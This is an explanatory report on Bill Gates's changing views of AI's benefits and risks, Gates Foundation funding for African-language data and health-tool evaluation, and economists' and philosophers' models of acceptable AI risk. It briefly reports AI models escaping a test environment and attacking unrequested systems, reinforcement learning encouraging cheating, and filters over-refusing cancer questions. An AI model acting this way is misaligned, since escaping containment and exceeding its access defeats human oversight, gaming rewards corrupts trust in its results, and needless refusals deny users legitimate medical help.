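Language data may be the part of the programme that companies are least likely to fund on their own. According to Observer, Gates wrote in the 2026 Goalkeepers Report that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6 percent of the time in English but more than 60 percent of the time in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. A voice assistant with the Yoruba error rate would be of little use to a patient, however good the underlying model's medical answers are. The Tribune's *Bill Gates pushes for ‘smart use’ of AI* cites the report's example from Malawi, where a model could mistranslate a pregnant woman who says her water has broken as saying she had "thrown away water". A health worker who relied on that translation could miss the start of labour.

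In September 2026 the foundation announced about $100 million for language data, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access* (2026). The foundation and other donors had earlier pledged $10 million to include African languages in AI models. The Google partnership will also support free voice and text datasets in more than 40 African languages. A week after the $1 billion announcement, the foundation introduced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The coalition plans to spend five years producing openly licensed datasets and tools for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are poorly represented in current AI models. Its members were still working out how to govern it.

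Open licences let any developer use the data, including one in Lagos with no link to the big companies. The datasets also stay useful when models change. Suzman told the Associated Press that the foundation would want to build them "even if AI was frozen right now", though he neither expects a freeze nor is calling for one. The dataset spending seems to be the part of the $1 billion plan that depends least on how fast frontier AI advances.

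### Paying for evaluation

In February 2026 the foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation launched Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH). The programme will spend $60 million on evaluations of AI health tools in poor countries, with $20 million from each funder, Devex reported. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) justified the programme by citing a Lancet study that found 86 randomized trials of AI health tools worldwide between 2018 and 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. A randomized trial decides by chance which people or clinics receive a tool, so that researchers can credit any difference between the groups to the tool.

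EVAH's first call for proposals covers software that helps frontline workers with tasks such as triage, diagnosis and referral in primary and community care. The tools must be past early development, and the funders give priority to those trained on representative data and designed for places with few resources. Local research teams co-lead the evaluations. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a network known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, and the African Population and Health Research Center manage the process and advise on study design.

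The studies will measure more than accuracy. Some will be randomized trials, and others will examine how a tool fits into a clinic's routine, what it costs at scale, and whether patients and staff trust it. Cost matters especially because a tool that slightly improves care could still be a bad use of a small health budget if the same money would have bought more malaria drugs. The funders have promised to publish all the findings openly, which is a useful protection because the Gates Foundation pays both to deploy AI tools and to test them, and could be tempted to play down a bad result.

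The foundation also gave $803,714 to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, to develop tools for assessing whether AI projects are effective and fair. The grant runs for 19 months from August 2025, according to the foundation's grants database (*Center for Global Development*, 2025).

EVAH's $60 million in funding is slightly more than Horizon1000's total, so the three funders are taking evaluation seriously. But EVAH opened its first call for applications a month after Horizon1000 promised to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. Researchers still had to apply, recruit clinics and follow patients, so most results are unlikely before 2027. Some clinics may therefore adopt AI before anyone knows whether similar tools helped elsewhere.

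A gradual rollout can also be a good trial. If organisers chose by lot which clinics got the software first, the clinics still waiting would serve as a comparison group. Ministries would learn, without any extra delay, whether the tool worked, and could stop the rollout if it did not.

### What the foundation's principles require

The foundation published six AI principles in 2023, committing to promote equity, design tools with people in low-income countries, proceed responsibly, protect privacy, build for fair access, and be open about its work. Two of these principles directly concern when to expand a tool.

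The foundation said it would proceed "in a step-wise fashion", starting with a limited set of uses and expanding as evidence accumulates. Suzman did not say how much evidence is enough, what kind it should be or who decides. A programme manager could reasonably read the principle as requiring a randomized trial that shows fewer deaths, or only a pilot that health workers liked.

The foundation's privacy principle calls for informed consent, a way to opt out, and materials in local languages before anyone collects sensitive data, as well as regular security checks. The foundation promised to set up a committee of outside experts on ethics and equity, and it now has an AI Ethics & Safety Advisory Committee, according to the Gates Foundation's *Harnessing AI to improve the lives and well-being of vulnerable communities*.

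Suzman introduced the Gates Foundation's updated principles in *Principles guiding our work with AI* (23 October 2026). In 2023 he had called for "care and caution" and focused on misinformation, bias and the higher error rates that people could face if their communities were missing from the training data. In 2026 he instead starts with who benefits. He writes that a few wealthy countries hold most of the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI, and that the people who shape it are largely those who have always been first in line. He adds that progress requires data systems that show who is being left behind, support for governments as they set their own priorities, and conditions that let private companies reach more communities.

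Both concerns are reasonable, but they can conflict, because avoiding errors may mean waiting for evidence while avoiding exclusion may mean starting soon. The foundation's spending has followed the concern about exclusion more closely. In February 2026 it acknowledged "limited evidence" about the effects of AI in poor countries, and seven months later it committed $1 billion. That doesn't necessarily break the 2023 promise, because datasets and pilots are ways of getting evidence, but putting a tool in hundreds of clinics without a good study would break it.

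### Access and safeguards

The Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, described the foundation as "focused less on funding safeguards" than on spreading the benefits of AI. This is accurate if "safeguards" means protection against the largest dangers Gates describes, such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. None of the four shares of the $1 billion is earmarked for such protection.

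The foundation does fund narrower safeguards, which protect the people who use a particular tool. EVAH could reveal that a diagnostic tool misses sick children, and better Yoruba data would prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. These safeguards would do nothing to stop a terrorist from using a chatbot to design a virus, although some of the foundation's money for vaccine discovery might help the world respond.

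One defence of this balance is that the foundation has 25 years of experience with clinics, vaccines and farms, while AI companies and governments are better placed to secure frontier models. Suzman takes roughly this view. He told the Associated Press that governments must regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and children's development while extending its humanitarian uses to poor communities.

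Gates's argument for spending on access also applies to safeguards. He says markets neglect the needs of people who can't pay. Markets also tend to neglect protection against a global catastrophe, because the benefit is spread over everyone and no single customer will pay for it. Gates doesn't think the companies have solved the problem. At the foundation's Goalkeepers event in September, he said of AI developers' work so far, "We failed to build in the right human values". An extra $50 million spent on safeguards, the price of Horizon1000, would be small compared with the companies' budgets, but it could support many independent researchers.

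## How Gates has weighed the benefits against the risks since 2023

Gates's account of what AI could do for poor countries has changed little since 2023, but his view of how fast the technology should advance has changed a lot. In 2023 he cited the benefits as a reason not to pause AI development. By August 2026 he would have welcomed a slower pace worldwide, and he used the benefits to identify applications that should advance faster anyway.

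| Statement | What he wanted faster | What he wanted slower | Main reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters interview, April 2023 | Good uses of AI | Nothing | A pause would be hard to carry out worldwide and would not solve the problems |
| "The risks of AI are real but manageable", July 2023 | Rules, and defences against misuse | Nothing | People have controlled dangerous inventions before |
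| Annual letter, January 2026 | AI medical advice for the countries that need it most | Nothing | Health workers are scarce, and poor countries usually wait longest |
| Essay, 26 August 2026 | Uses in health, farming and education; new institutions | AI advances worldwide, if anyone had a credible plan; the replacement of workers | Benefits and problems are arriving together, and people need time to prepare |
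| Interviews, September 2026 | AI in African languages, clinics, schools and farms | "Some degree" of slowing | AI can already help people carry out grave attacks |
| Letter to Congress, 4 December 2026 | New medicines, tutoring, trials of AI in public services | He would prefer a slower pace, but his seven steps don't include one | Serious harm may come within a few years |

### 2023: the benefits as a reason not to pause

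In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (Reuters, 2023) reported Gates's first public comments after the letter. He said a pause would not "solve the challenges" and that he found it hard to understand how one could work globally. He thought it would be better to focus on how best to use the advances.

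Gates's doubt about enforcement would have been reason enough to oppose a pause, because a pause that only some laboratories observe does little for safety, whether or not AI helps anyone. A pause would sacrifice the "huge benefits" he also mentioned. He didn't say whether he would have supported a pause that every country kept to, and his later answer on that point is quite different.

A month later he added another argument. An interviewer asked whether he could guarantee that the "good guys" would develop stronger AI first, and Fortune (2023) quoted his reply: "If you stop the good guys you can guarantee it won't happen." If he is right, a partial pause does harm, because careful developers lose ground to careless ones. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had become one of the field's best-known critics, also opposed a moratorium at the time.

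Gates set out his view of the risks that July, in an essay called "The risks of AI are real but manageable". *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reported that Gates thought people were being overdramatic about both how good and how bad AI would be. He argued mainly from history. After the first car crashes, people did not ban cars but brought in speed limits, safety standards and driving licences, and he thought AI was at a similarly early stage. He expected AI to affect work about as much as the personal computer had.

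He also repeated his opposition to a pause, arguing that criminals would keep building new tools, so the people defending against them should too. He wanted governments to act, though, and suggested a global body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The argument depends heavily on AI resembling the car or the computer. If it does, people can enjoy the benefits while governments write the rules, and holding the technology back achieves very little.

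### Doubts about the time available

For some time after that, Gates worried more about who would use AI than about AI itself. On the podcast *Leading*, in an interview that PC Gamer covered in January 2024 or later, he said the danger was people with ill intent having more powerful AI than everyone else, rather than AI getting out of control. He also said that nobody was going to stop AI development globally.

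By the middle of 2025, Gates was less sure that people could adapt. He told CNN, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), that AI was "improving at a rate that surprises me", and asked whether it had come so fast "that you don't have time to adjust to it". He did not yet propose slowing AI down.

His January 2026 letter made stronger claims about AI but recommended much the same policy. According to Pringle (2026), he believed AI would change society more than anything else humans have created, and he named misuse by bad actors and disruption of the job market as the two big challenges of the next decade. He asked for better management of both, and he wanted AI medical advice to reach the neediest countries as soon as it was available elsewhere. He still saw the benefits as a reason for speed and did not ask anyone to slow down.

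### The essay of 26 August 2026

*The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) sets out a new position in nearly 6,000 words. Gates told the New York Times, in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he was speaking out because recent models had far surpassed his expectations and because the industry had ignored milestones it once said would call for more caution.

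Gates listed five such milestones for GeekWire: models that help people make biological weapons, models that help them attack computer systems, emotional dependence on machines, large-scale job losses, and AI that escapes human control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

#### Why he wants more time

Gates writes in the essay that he has wished for faster innovation for as long as he can remember, but that his feelings about AI are "more complicated" because its benefits and problems are arriving at the same time.

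He explains this by rejecting the comparisons he relied on in 2023. Gates argues that the American shift from farm work to office work took generations and created jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI can do the thinking too, and companies can adopt it quickly. A firm that uses AI to cut its prices pushes its competitors to do the same, and if existing firms hold back, start-ups will do it. Workers would then have to retrain while other industries were also cutting jobs.

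Gates writes that the people who need the most time are those who have the least. His examples are an accounting worker replaced by a bot and a worker earning $20 an hour who loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. These are mostly people in rich countries, while a farmer in Malawi who has no weather forecast gains nothing from waiting longer for one.

However, some developing countries could lose office jobs well before their clinics get a good AI adviser. Gates expects customer support to be among the first jobs affected, and call centres employ very large numbers of people in India and the Philippines.

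#### What he says about a slowdown

Gates writes that if someone had "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally", he "would likely support it", as quoted in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, but he adds that he doesn't think it will happen. According to Gizmodo, he blames geopolitical and economic incentives that push everyone the other way.

He doesn't define "credible", but judging by the obstacles he names, a plan would have to bind both American and Chinese developers and give each side a way to check on the other. Gizmodo reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the recently departed head of Google DeepMind had backed a global committee to monitor and pace AI development, but that competition had mostly overshadowed such ideas.

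GeekWire reported that Gates hears people in the industry say, "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too". Each company fears that if it stops alone, a rival will take the lead. In 2023 Gates treated this kind of problem as a reason to reject a pause, but in 2026 he sees it as a reason for governments to step in, since a rule that binds every company lets each one be careful without falling behind.

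The words "likely" and "credible" keep his position quite flexible. He has not endorsed any particular proposal or said that one laboratory or country should stop by itself. NDTV's *"Innovation Champion" Bill Gates' Stunning U-Turn On AI* called the change a U-turn, which is right about what he wants, but in both 2023 and 2026 he thought a global halt was unlikely.

#### What he wants to speed up

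Gates devotes a large part of the essay to the benefits. He criticises both people who see only the upside of AI and people who see only its dangers. In the extracts published by Il Foglio, he says that maximising the benefits matters as much as minimising the harms. Besides farming and education, he discusses health care, public services and scientific research. AI could help families apply for food aid or student grants, and it could help researchers with cancer treatments and nuclear energy. His main American example in health is Viz.ai, software that nearly 2,000 hospitals in the United States use to check medical scans for strokes and other emergencies.

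Gates stresses throughout that AI "can" bring these benefits. He writes that none of them will reach everyone automatically, so governments and philanthropies need to make that happen. The Gates Foundation will promote beneficial uses of AI, including in Africa.

Gates also warns in the essay that unless leaders find solutions to the disruption, some groups will push to stop AI development and deployment altogether. A badly managed transition could therefore deprive poor countries of their clinics' AI software, even if that software had caused no harm. By this argument, even someone who cares only about the benefits has a reason to want strong safety rules.

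Gates also told Axios that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" while the bad, apart from robots, is imminent. This outlook is worse than the essay's, in which both arrive together, and it strengthens the case for treating harmful and useful uses differently. If harmful uses spread on their own and useful ones need support, a general slowdown would leave the useful ones just as far behind.

### Institutions, reserved jobs and a targeted tax

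Gates puts new institutions first among the essay's three proposals, because no existing agency covers everything AI affects. A labour ministry, for example, may understand the job market but not the safety risks. He wants national bodies that can set priorities across departments, and an international organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He says this will take years and require some cooperation between the United States and China.

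His second idea is "Human Reserved", a set of jobs that people decide to keep for humans even when machines could do them. His examples are caring for the dying and telling a patient about an incurable disease. AI could also enter some occupations slowly, over years or decades. GeekWire reported that he had worked through ways to raise the reserved share of work to 40 percent, using shorter working days and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work.

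The benefits affect Gates's policy proposals most directly in his tax on AI tokens and robots. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off a robot at once as a business expense, so the tax system favours the robot. Gates wants to correct this and use the money for retraining and a stronger safety net, but without slowing "purely beneficial uses of AI, like making medicine and education cheaper".

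Gates says the tax would slow the rush away from human labour "a little", and his own figures suggest the effect would indeed be small. The employer's share of American payroll tax is 7.65 percent, which brings the cost of a $20-an-hour worker to about $21.50. The same rate on a $10-an-hour robot would bring its cost to about $10.80, still half as much. To make the two equally expensive, the government would have to tax the robot at more than 100 percent. A tax that high would raise much more money, slow adoption much more, and make the exemptions much more important.

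Exemptions would be hard to write because the same model can answer a nurse's question and replace a clerk, and the tokens look the same in both cases. Companies would also have an incentive to describe their software as educational. A government could exempt particular products, sales to low-income countries, or particular buyers, such as registered clinics and schools. Gates hasn't said which he prefers.

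In health care, too, whether AI is "purely beneficial" depends heavily on place. In the essay, Gates warns that AI will take over tasks from trained workers, including triaging patients, but he also hopes it will offer triage in Africa. In a rich country, AI would probably make medicine cheaper largely by reducing the staff time each patient needs, which his tax is supposed to discourage. In a district with unfilled nursing posts, AI would add care without taking anyone's job, at least until the government could afford to fill those posts.

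### The interviews of September 2026

When the foundation announced its $1 billion on 15 September, Gates described his approach to NPR, which receives money from the foundation, as "minimizing the bad, while we accelerate the very positive things" (*As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word*, 2026). He put the $1 billion in the second category, and said hundreds of thousands of farmers in Asia and Africa were already using AI tools to become far more productive.

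He added that "some degree of slowing down may be important" so that the rest of society could catch up and limit the harms "without reducing the good stuff significantly". This is the closest he has come to saying how much benefit he would give up for safety. He seems willing to lose some, but not a large part.

Gates told NDTV that it was "pretty stunning" to find himself writing that the world should consider slowing down, after a lifetime of championing innovations such as better seeds and vaccines. He called AI a rare case in which people may not be ready for an innovation. He also said he had started to worry about loss of control sooner than he expected, citing the Hugging Face incident in July, when autonomous OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and reached the internet. He said reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, had unexpectedly encouraged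 shortcuts and cheating.

In a Reuters interview summarised by Newsit's *Μπιλ Γκέιτς* (2026), Gates said no government had dealt with AI as fully as it should, though he saw especially large potential in health. He compared AI to the aliens in films whose arrival makes the United States, China and everyone else cooperate.

Gates described the dangers in stronger terms at the end of the month. On NBC's *Meet the Press* he said AI was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths", according to IBTimes Australia's *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane'*. He added that misuse by people was a bigger near-term danger than loss of control.

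Two days later, on Ezra Klein's podcast, he called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near". Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reported that Gates wanted compulsory safeguards and monitoring on all models, including open ones. Gates cited the safety rules for drugs, aircraft and cars. He had also used cars in 2023, to show that people can live with a dangerous invention, but now his point was that they need rules to do it.

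In the same interview, Gates complained that Anthropic had set the filters on two of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, too high, so that people who asked about cancer ended up with a smaller model. A clinic's questions about tuberculosis or Ebola could also trigger filters meant to stop biological attacks. Gates thus wants stronger controls overall but looser ones for medicine, and filters can provide both only if they can distinguish health workers from attackers.

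Gates told Africa.com that AI farming tools were moving fastest and that health and education needed more care (Whitehead, 2026, *Gates: AI's Benefits Depend on Choices Being Made Now*). He still saw a "huge" upside for Africa within five years.

By October he had a clearer fallback if AI development did not slow down. In an interview on the *Decoder* podcast, summarised in Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨：AI是有史以来最危险的技术* (2026), he argued that no company could slow down alone once several were competing, and that nobody had a verifiable plan for slowing down together. He therefore considered compulsory government review of the most capable models the realistic option.

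### The letter to Congress of 4 December 2026

Gates's December letter, *My open letter to Congress about AI*, proposed seven steps for lawmakers to begin in January 2027. In it, he called the comparison between AI and personal computers or the internet "totally misleading", though he had made a version of that comparison himself in July 2023.

He wrote that he wanted to maximise the benefits and prevent the problems, and that this would be "a lot easier if the technology were advancing at a slower pace", according to ANI's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety*. But the problems may cause significant harm in the next few years. None of the seven steps is a limit on the pace of development. Having decided that a slowdown is unlikely, he asked Congress for things it could do without one:

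1. Use AI in congressional offices.
2. Use it to improve public services.
3. Give one body across the government responsibility for AI policy.
4. Prepare for job losses.
5. Require developers to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing advanced models.
6. Protect children who use AI companions.
7. Strengthen defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

The evaluations in the fifth step would cover biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Infobae's *Bill Gates promueve regular la IA con siete reglas* (2026) added that companies would report serious incidents through a standard system. ANI and Infobae describe a duty to disclose, and neither mentions a power to block a release. That looks weaker than the compulsory review Gates supported in October. In August he had also criticised the Trump administration's voluntary testing programme, asking GeekWire what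 threshold the programme examined and what would happen when a model crossed it. Congress would have to answer the same questions before his fifth step could stop a dangerous model.

The second step applies his argument about poor countries to the United States. Infobae reported that he wants AI to extend health care in rural and underserved areas, through pilot programmes that agencies evaluate and that still let people get help from a human. He said AI could speed up the development of medicines and vaccines. He wrote that AI should support teachers but not replace them, because teaching is one of the jobs he would reserve for humans. He also suggested changing tax rules to favour employment over automation.

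Gates presented privacy protection as a way to spread the benefits, since people adopt technology they trust. According to Infobae's *Bill Gates sobre comparar la IA con los PC e internet* (2026), he ended by telling Congress that it has a large say in how fast people adopt American AI and whether it does more good than harm. A legislature can affect the speed of adoption through public programmes, taxes and rules, but the speed of development also depends on laboratories in other countries.

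### His reasoning, step by step

Gates has never set out his position as a formal argument. The version below is a reconstruction, and it marks which steps he has stated and which are inferences. The argument from 2023 goes like this:

1. AI will bring huge benefits, above all where doctors and teachers are scarce. (Stated.)
2. Its risks resemble those of earlier inventions, and people can control them while development continues. (Stated.)
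3. A pause would be hard to carry out worldwide, and the people most likely to misuse AI would ignore it. (Stated.)
4. A pause would therefore delay the benefits without reducing the risks much. (Inferred.)
5. So developers should carry on, and everyone should concentrate on using AI well. (Stated.)

The argument from 2026 is longer:

1. The benefits and problems of AI are arriving together, and the problems may do serious harm within a few years. (Stated.)
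2. Building institutions to manage them will take years. (Stated.)
3. Slower progress worldwide would therefore help, and he would probably support a credible plan for it. (Stated.)
4. Nobody is likely to produce one, because competition between companies and countries is too strong. (Stated.)
5. Governments should therefore make safety checks compulsory and slow the replacement of workers. (Stated.)
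6. In the poorest countries AI will do more good than harm, because it can fill gaps left by a shortage of doctors, teachers and farm advisers. (Stated.)
7. Speeding up useful applications there adds little to the dangers elsewhere. (Inferred.)
8. So governments should exempt such uses from measures meant to slow AI, and philanthropies should speed them up. (Partly stated. He asks for an exemption from the tax, and his foundation is paying for faster deployment. Extending the exemption to other measures is an inference.)

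Between 2023 and 2026, Gates stopped believing that AI's risks were like those of earlier inventions, but he kept his belief in the benefits and his doubts about a global halt. He had seen the benefits as a reason not to pause largely because he thought the risks were manageable without a pause. Once he thought that people might not be ready, he no longer considered the benefits enough to justify full speed, and he used them to decide what to exempt from a slowdown.

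The argument depends heavily on the inference that deployment in poor countries adds little danger. That inference is reasonable for a crop-disease app that runs on an existing model or for a set of Yoruba recordings, but weaker for medical advice that depends on better models, which a slowdown would delay. Gates has said he would likely support a slowdown anyway, which implies that he would accept some delay, but he hasn't said how much.

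Two of Gates's forecasts are also in tension. He told Axios that on the current course there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome", yet he expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries. Both can be true if the harm is mostly lost jobs and damaged childhoods in rich countries. They are harder to reconcile if the harm includes a billion deaths, because a pandemic or a loss of control over AI would also harm poor countries such as Rwanda. His forecast for the poorest countries therefore probably covers the everyday effects of AI and leaves out catastrophes, though he has not said so.

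### No figure for acceptable risk

Gates does not say in any of these statements what chance of catastrophe he would accept in return for the benefits. The nearest he comes to an estimate is "a very high chance", which isn't a number and covers any outcome that is bad on balance, from mass unemployment to extinction. The billion deaths he mentioned on NBC describe how large a disaster could be, not how likely it is.

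Gates hasn't put a figure on the benefits either. Without both numbers, nobody can work out from his statements how long a slowdown he would support, or how many deaths it could cause before he stopped supporting it. GeekWire quoted him asking about loss of control: "I mean, what kind of risk have we chosen to run here?"

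## The view that delay costs lives, and how much risk that could justify

Gates would accept some delay in AI for the sake of safety, but he hasn't said how much. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks any slowdown would be wrong because AI could save lives. An economist and a philosopher have calculated how large a risk of extinction AI's benefits could justify, and their answers range from no risk to any risk short of certain extinction, depending on the assumptions.

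### Andreessen: slowing down as a form of killing

Andreessen (2023), whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and gave car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as examples of what AI could prevent.

Gates came fairly close to this argument at Butaro, when he called it an injustice for life-saving tools to reach Africa last. But he was talking about tools for clinics with too few staff, while Andreessen applies the argument to all AI everywhere.

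He can do that because he sees almost no risk from AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published four months before the manifesto, he called the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He asked the people who disagree what evidence would prove them wrong, which was a fair question in 2023. There is now some evidence against his own view. The OpenAI agents that escaped in the Hugging Face incident attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. The incident was far from an extinction, but it weakens the claim that people control AI like any other program.

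Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he would rely on existing criminal law and on using AI for defence. His greatest fear is that China will dominate the technology, so he wants American companies to build as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open-source models.

Andreessen also expects the benefits to spread on their own. His manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of its economic value and the rest goes to society. Gates thinks markets neglect people who can't pay, and the history of the Hib vaccine supports him. If Gates is right, faster development would save fewer children in poor countries than Andreessen's argument implies, unless someone also pays to get the tools to them.

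### Amodei: the same hopes at a slower pace

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is at least as optimistic about the benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into the 5 to 10 years after its arrival, curing most diseases and speeding up growth in developing countries. He also wrote that narrowing global inequality would take deliberate effort, so his view of markets is closer to Gates's than to Andreessen's.

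In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei still wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But he also wrote that "building it too fast is reckless" and asked companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Hindustan Times, he thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research.

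Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, described a plan that starts with giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and wider global coordination would follow, perhaps with a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic had committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

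This would have surprised some critics. Earlier in 2026 the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom accused Amodei and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of arguing for accelerationism, meaning a faster race to advanced AI, and called the position abhorrent.

If Amodei is right about cures, even a one-year delay would lead to a great many deaths. He accepts that loss of life because he thinks the extra safety is worth more. Whether it is depends on how many people would die and how much safer the delay would make AI, and neither he nor Andreessen has offered a calculation.

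### Jones: how much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year that people use it, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and humanity runs a risk *δ* of extinction. Jones asks how many years people should keep using it.

Jones measures both sides in the same currency. From the values economists put on a life, he takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as *v(c)*, where *c* is consumption. Running the AI for one more year gains *g* and loses *δ* times *v(c)*, and people should stop when the two are equal:

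*v(c\*) = g / δ*

If the AI produces growth of 10 percent a year with an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, the expected loss at today's American living standard is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent, so it makes sense to use the AI. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the loss is 12 percent, and people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show the trade-off.

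As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them and extra money matters less. They stop accepting the risk from AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma (*γ*).

With gamma at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With gamma at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people would run the same AI for only four and a half years, becoming 57 percent richer and accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones notes that a large literature in economics favours values of gamma above 1.

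#### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's other model asks for the largest one-time extinction risk that people should accept in order to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. His results were:

| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
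| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With gamma at 1 or below, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. With gamma at 2, it would justify a risk of at most 7.1 percent, because wellbeing in the model has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. If the average American's life today scores 6, the highest possible score is 7, so the gamble risks losing 6 to gain 1. That would justify a risk of at most one in seven, but ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the figure to one in fourteen.

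The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones points out that deaths prevented are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both affect the chance of staying alive. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, which gives later years less weight, the future becomes worth a third more, and that alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction. Extra consumption raises the justifiable risk only a little.

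In Jones's model, poorer people are more willing to gamble because extra consumption is worth more to them. Jones gives no figures for this, but they can be calculated from his formula. With gamma at 2 and the safer of the two technologies, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a total risk of about 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for the American. This calculation assumes that the person receives the 10 percent growth, which a farmer in Malawi might not. Malawi and the United States also can't choose different levels of extinction risk.

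The model leaves out one option that matters a great deal here, as Jones acknowledges: waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

### Bostrom: when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He argues that going without superintelligence is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. His calculation includes only the interests of people alive now.

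He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that age the chance of dying is about 0.07 percent a year, and a person who kept it permanently would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

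*(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. Most of that number comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent.

#### How long to wait

A choice between now and never is too crude, since people can also wait. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of waiting lets safety research cut the risk by some percentage, but some people die before the launch and miss the benefits. The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

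*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

where *m₀* is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, *m₁* is the chance afterwards, and *r* is the speed at which safety improves. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5 percent, or one in 40, and *m₁* at 0.07 percent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the chance of extinction is down to 19 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that means waiting about eight months. Starting from 50 percent, it means waiting about nine years.

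Many people will think it mad to launch at a 19 percent risk, and that figure depends on a death rate that is too high. Bostrom treats 40 remaining years of life as a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are decades away from dying. With 0.75 percent in the formula, the acceptable risk drops from 19 percent to 6 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait is probably a little shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

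He does test many other assumptions. Giving less weight to distant years and valuing each extra year less as life gets longer both favour a later launch. Better quality of life after the launch usually favours an earlier one. In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, so the best time to pause is after developers have built it and before they deploy it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These pauses usually last months or a few years.

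Bostrom doesn't think his models settle policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into less careful countries or into the military. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, AI could also leap forward when it ends.

#### What the poor would gain

Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the optimal delay. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people also die younger, and he finds that they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

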